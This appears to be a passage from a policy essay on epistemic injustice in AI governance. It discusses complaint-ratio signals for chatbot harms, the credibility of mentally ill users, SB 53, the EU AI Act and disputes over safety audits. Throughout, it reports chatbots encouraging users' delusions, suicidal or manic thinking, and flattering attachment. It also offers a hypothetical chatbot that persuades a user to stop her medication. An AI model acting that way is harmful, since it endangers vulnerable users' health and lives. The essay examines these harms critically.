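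Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, 30 of which describe delusions, and 1,000 reports about other chatbots, 40 of which do. The shares are 30/200 = 0.15 and 40/1,000 = 0.04, so the ratio is 0.15/0.04 = 3.75. Analysts commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as a signal, provided there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. This example meets all three conditions, and the regulator needs no usage data from a firm to show it.

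A signal justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the chatbot causes delusions. Publicity can produce a signal. If 20 of the 30 people wrote in only because they had read about a famous lawsuit, without them the chatbot would have 10 such reports out of 180, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. People who are already unwell may also prefer a certain chatbot because it is friendlier. Duplicate reports can also inflate the count, since a case like Raine's might be reported to the regulator by his parents, a state and a newspaper reader.

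The ratio can also hide a real problem. Suppose a billing error brings in 600 more complaints about the chatbot. The 30 reports of delusions now make up a smaller share of the 800 total complaints, and the ratio drops to 0.94, even though the people who reported delusions are no better off.

To find out whether the chatbot is the cause, the regulator would have to compare similar people who used it more and less, or who used different versions. That would probably require the firm's data. The ratio can't replace the missing rate, but someone outside the firm can use the ratio to decide when the rate is worth demanding.

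This method needs a shared collection of reports about many products, but complaints about chatbots mostly go to the firms that make them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on press coverage. A single entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), covers seven lawsuits. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but newspapers write more about ChatGPT than about its small rivals, and more about deaths than about lost sleep, so a ratio based on the monitor would partly measure what editors find interesting.

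### Neighbours of a data centre

People who never use a chatbot may still have evidence about the harm AI does. In 2025 residents of Boxtown, a mostly black neighbourhood in Memphis, complained about air pollution from the gas turbines powering a nearby data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The city's mayor said only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, had the site photographed from the air with a thermal camera and reported that 33 were giving off heat.

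The residents knew what they smelled and whether their children were coughing, but the company knew how many turbines it was running. In that respect, they were in the same position as Small. Their complaints also could not establish what caused the coughing, because the area already had a lot of industry.

But the argument about missing rates is weaker for the residents, because outsiders can measure the air, and aerial images can partly replace the company's records. Outsiders have no similar way to check a chatbot's logs. In another respect the residents are worse off than Small, who could stop using ChatGPT, while they have to breathe the local air.

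The mayor may have trusted the company's figure, which would be a mistake about the company and not a prejudice against the residents. If an official instead ignored the residents because he thought people in poor neighbourhoods always complain, that would be a testimonial injustice. It would probably be systematic, since they may meet the same attitude from doctors and landlords.

### Mental illness, age and class

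If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, it harms him and also gives other people a reason to doubt him when he reports the harm. Few other products damage their users' credibility in this way. A broken leg, for example, does not make someone a worse witness to the accident that caused it.

The doubt is reasonable on some subjects. During his episode, Brooks was wrong about mathematics and the safety of the internet, but he was right about what ChatGPT had told him, which anyone could check in the transcript. Listeners should therefore ask which of a speaker's claims the illness affects. Coady draws a similar distinction between what powerless people do not know and what others wrongly refuse to believe.

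*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and that he then attempted suicide. His diagnosis is relevant to what caused the attempt, because he might have become manic without ChatGPT, but not to what ChatGPT wrote to him. The same is true of what OpenAI called "difficult facts" about Adam Raine's mental health.

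OpenAI relied on a suicidal teenager's messages in its own defence, pointing out that Adam Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). That use is legitimate, but a firm that treats such messages as good evidence in court cannot consistently treat them as worthless when a user sends them to its support team.

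Suppose a user with bipolar disorder sends a regulator her transcript, and he doesn't open it because he thinks mentally ill people imagine things. This would be about as clear as a case of testimonial injustice involving AI could be, because he is prejudiced against a social group, the same prejudice affects her in other parts of life, and he has ignored evidence that would have corrected it. She also meets all five of Byskov's conditions if she is disadvantaged in other ways.

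Age and class could have similar effects. An official might assume that a fourteen-year-old is being dramatic, or that a complaint with bad spelling is not worth reading. Brooks never finished high school, according to Florida's complaint, but he was patient enough to write three times and lucky that a former OpenAI researcher read his transcripts.

Altman's phrase about "mentally fragile" users may encourage this kind of prejudice, even if he did not intend it to. It treats the problem as the user's, so anyone who complains seems to be admitting to an illness. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that the seven lawsuits of November 2025 claim ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no history of mental health problems. Clinicians also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be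 prone to delusional thinking.

Researchers can disregard people's testimony even while paying close attention to them. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) write in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* that others often discount what women, and trans women in particular, report about their own health. They add that technology research can observe marginalised people without treating them as observers in their own right. A chatbot user could be counted among OpenAI's 560,000 without anyone having asked her what happened. OpenAI sensibly consulted more than 170 clinicians about how ChatGPT should respond, but those who rated its responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Users who had been through such conversations might have noticed things that the clinicians missed.

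However, OpenAI's record suggests that commercial interest mattered more than prejudice. When it released a safer and less flattering model in August 2025, some users complained that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI counts similar emotional attachment as a warning sign, so it had an easy excuse to disregard them. Instead, Altman announced in mid-October that ChatGPT could be a friend again. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI gave these users what they wanted even though they seemed fragile, probably because doing so was good for business.

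Prejudice would be easier to detect when a firm or regulator receives identical evidence from different people. Suppose a user who mentions her bipolar disorder sends a chatbot transcript to a support team, and her psychiatrist later sends the same transcript. The team should give more weight to the psychiatrist's opinion on whether the conversation made the user's condition worse. But if it accepts only the psychiatrist's copy as proof of what the chatbot wrote, it is judging the sender rather than the transcript.

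## What each diagnosis would have firms and governments change

If a firm's staff disbelieve people out of prejudice, the firm has to change how it handles reports, because publishing a chatbot's failure rate would not make a support team open a transcript from a user it considers unstable. Publication is the remedy when the public lacks a test result. The table matches each wrong to its remedies.

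| Wrong | What a firm would change | What a government would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility deficit | Let outsiders test its models without losing their accounts, and answer reports with reasons | Protect good-faith testers, and read reports from the public | The speaker may still lack the firm's data |
| Credibility excess | Disclose which experts it pays | Publish witnesses' interests, look beyond the usual witnesses, and record how each firm's past assurances turned out | Officials may still describe the problem in the firm's terms |
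| Refused concepts | Give users, workers and critics a say in which harms it counts | Give them a say in which harms firms must report | The firm may count a harm and hide the total |
| Unfair share of knowledge | Publish results, run missing tests, and warn people in words they can use | Require disclosure, and check what firms leave out | Officials may still disbelieve the people harmed |

A firm can meet a duty to answer a report without agreeing with it. When Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI about his delusions, an adequate answer would have come from someone who had compared his transcripts with the company's log and could tell him what they found. The corresponding protection for researchers is the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

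### Why disclosure is not enough

Suppose a firm publishes an honest risk report stating that its chatbot encourages delusions in one of every 1,000 long conversations. A user then writes in to say that this happened to her. A support worker who has read the report might think the user is almost certainly mistaken, since 99.9% of long conversations have no such problem.

He would be wrong, because people whose conversations go badly are more likely to complain. Out of a million long conversations, each with a different user, 1,000 would go badly. If one in ten of those users complains, and one in 10,000 of the other users complains by mistake, the firm gets 100 valid complaints and about 100 mistaken ones. About half the complaints are valid, and the worker could often tell which ones by opening the log. An accurate report could make him less likely to believe her if he misreads it.

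Disclosures can also be too vague or incomplete to be useful. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to enforce a rule requiring makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Irish research group AIAL, assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information among them. Training data is not evidence of hazards, but a firm could describe its safety tests just as vaguely.

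A firm can publish totals only for the harms it counts. The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents with input from "those who will be obligated to report". That is reasonable, since engineers know what their logs can show, but the recommendation does not mention the people an incident might hurt.

### Seven policy options

Ezell and Bucknall propose seven categories of policy against the four ways firms can keep people from understanding a risk. They did not design the categories around kinds of epistemic injustice, so how well each fits depends on how a government uses it. The second column gives a possible use for each.

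| Policy option | Possible use | Wrong it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Improve scientific oversight | Independent scientists check how a firm designed its tests | Credibility excess |
| Alter liability and immunity rules | A firm pays more if it hid the result | Unfair share of knowledge |
| Externalise risk assessments | An outside body tests the model | Credibility excess, and outsiders' lack of access |
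| Limit confidentiality protections | A firm cannot keep a failure rate secret in a settlement | Unfair share of knowledge |
| Protect people who report risks | A firm cannot dismiss an engineer for warning a regulator | Unfair share of knowledge |
| Expand legal privileges | A firm can investigate its own faults without giving its notes to a court | Unfair share, if it leads to more investigations |
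| Mandate experimentation | A firm must test long conversations | Unfair share, where nobody has the answer |

Whistleblower protection keeps an engineer safe when she speaks up, but a regulator can still disbelieve or ignore her. Legal privilege could leave an injured user worse off, because she may need the notes it protects. A government could reduce this harm by protecting the firm's discussion of a fault but not the test results.

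Five of the seven options mainly concern who has evidence, and none of them directly addresses refused concepts. Mandatory experiments would help with refused concepts if outsiders had a say in what to test.

### What the law requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and results. Developers may redact trade secrets and some other material, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. Like Anthropic's policy, the law sets no date for reconsidering a redaction.

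The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

These duties do much less for users. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon, so a thousand separate suicides would not qualify. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but that definition is also narrow. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to Services Australia 29 days after documenting it, injured nobody and apparently did not meet the definition.

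Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. This need not reflect prejudice, because the office could receive thousands of mistaken reports, but the wording would allow an official to leave every public report unread. The law also requires firms to give people a way to contact them, but not to reply, whereas an employee who works on these risks and reports a danger anonymously inside a large firm is entitled to monthly updates.

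SB 53 protects such employees if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the firm. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so this part of the law might give little help to Tomek Korbak, who said that OpenAI had cited his communication with METR as its reason for dismissing him. California's general whistleblower law still applies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, had recommended both protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, but SB 53 includes only the whistleblower protection.

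The public will also learn little from what firms tell the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are assessments of models that firms use internally. From January 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year.

California has taken a small step to address refused concepts, but it reviews the wrong definitions. Each year a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of two kinds of developer, with input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government. The law does not require it to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the terms that determine which harms the law covers. The same law reserves seats for labour representatives and consumer advocates on a body that will plan a public computing cluster. Legislators could have given similar people a say in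 defining harms.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also concerns severe risks. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union goes further for individual victims. Under its AI Act, a death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Makers of the most capable models must report such incidents to the authorities. A case like Adam Raine's could qualify if the evidence supported his parents' claims. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, firms send their safety reports to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

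### What six firms promised, and who may publish the findings

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

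The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. By the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

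None of these commitments includes publishing what the auditors find. In August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which officials can review frontier models, but the administration does not plan to publish it either, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public therefore cannot check which models the officials review.

For now, contracts largely determine what evaluators can publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce has better terms for its current work at OpenAI. It has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms provide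 no appeal outside OpenAI and its foundation.

A source told Reuters that information firms regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. Contracts will not remove that overlap, so someone other than the firm should decide the difficult cases. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved but not what they concluded, so it does not resolve the problem either.

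*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. These are good remedies for credibility excess. The proposed audits would cover addiction to AI and self-harm, which SB 53 leaves out.

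*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Apollo Research's complaint about its narrow access a mischaracterisation. OpenAI also says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do, the dispute matters beyond OpenAI, because other firms could treat a similarly narrow assessment as sufficient.

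### One complaint at a firm with every remedy

Imagine a bookkeeper with bipolar disorder who talks to a chatbot for five hours. It tells her that her medication is dulling a rare gift, and she stops taking it. After a week in hospital she sends the firm her transcript.

An employee compares the transcript with the log, without seeing her name or diagnosis, and finds they match. He must reply within ten days, so he tells her that the chatbot did write those words and that the firm is investigating. Her account of the hospital goes to a clinician because he cannot check it against the log.

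The complaint does not fit the firm's list of harms, which has categories for self-harm and for false medical claims. The chatbot said nothing false about the drug. A panel that includes former patients and has the power to add categories decides to add one for cases in which a chatbot turns users against their treatment.

An outside researcher then runs 4,000 simulated long conversations and finds ten cases, or one in 400. In short conversations she finds one in 20,000. The firm publishes both rates and puts a warning in the app, but withholds the prompts until it has fixed the fault.

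At a hearing, the firm testifies that nearly all conversations are safe, which is true. The committee also hears from the bookkeeper and the researcher, knows who funds each witness, and has a record of the firm's earlier assurances. It can compare the overall share of conversations that are safe with the share among people who talk for hours.

Without the other remedies, the public might have received a risk report with no figure for this harm. The remedies cannot establish that the chatbot caused the bookkeeper's relapse. Executives could also believe everything she told them and still decide that a fix was too expensive.

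The process also has to work when a complaint is wrong. The employee might check the log and find that she had asked the chatbot to play a character who distrusts doctors, and had left that message out of her complaint. The employee would then tell her so and reject the complaint on that evidence.

### Whether the label adds anything

A sceptic could say that deception, negligence and duties to warn already justify these changes. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that even voluntary AI standards can matter in American negligence cases, because courts consider what was reasonable and not just what was common. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A firm that skips an inexpensive test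 of long conversations could lose a case on similar grounds, without anyone having to prove prejudice.

The sceptic is mostly right about disclosure. A negligence claim usually requires an injury, but legislators can require publication before one occurs, as California's did. The findings in SB 53 refer to transparency, accountability and public trust, and do not depend on a theory of how people can be wronged as knowers.

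The case for sharing the power to define harms is less simple. The tugboat reasoning works only for losses that somebody has counted, and a harm with no category goes uncounted. Kierans and colleagues also have an ordinary answer to this problem, that AI standards should require diverse expertise and the views of affected groups. They cite research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Their proposal would bring outsiders into the discussion, but Dotson's cave example explains why outsiders also need some power over the list of harms.

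The diagnosis of epistemic injustice matters most when listening to people brings too little practical benefit to justify the effort. Suppose a firm calculates that transcripts from users with a mental illness take three times as long to check and reveal no faults that other complaints miss. It could stop reading them without making its product any less safe, and a negligence lawyer might have little to object to. But the firm would still be treating these users as people whose word is not worth checking. The idea of epistemic injustice explains why it owes them an answer anyway, and why a firm that wrongly disbelieved someone should tell her she was right, even if it has already compensated her for her injury.

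Using the label has drawbacks, however. Anyone who alleges testimonial injustice is accusing somebody of prejudice, and in most of the disputed cases nobody can show it. If Brooks accused OpenAI of prejudice and failed to prove it, the company could use that failure to distract from the emails, which show that it did not deal with his complaint. Firms that fear such accusations may also tell their staff to write less down, which would leave outsiders with even less evidence.

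Firms and governments can avoid much of this by changing procedures without accusing anyone. Universities mark exams anonymously without first proving that an examiner is biased, and a firm can likewise hide a user's diagnosis from the person who checks her transcript. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her protected warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the firm has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A similar rule could require a firm to explain itself if a user showed that she had sent an accurate transcript and the firm had done nothing. If the explanation turned out to be her diagnosis, she would have evidence of prejudice.
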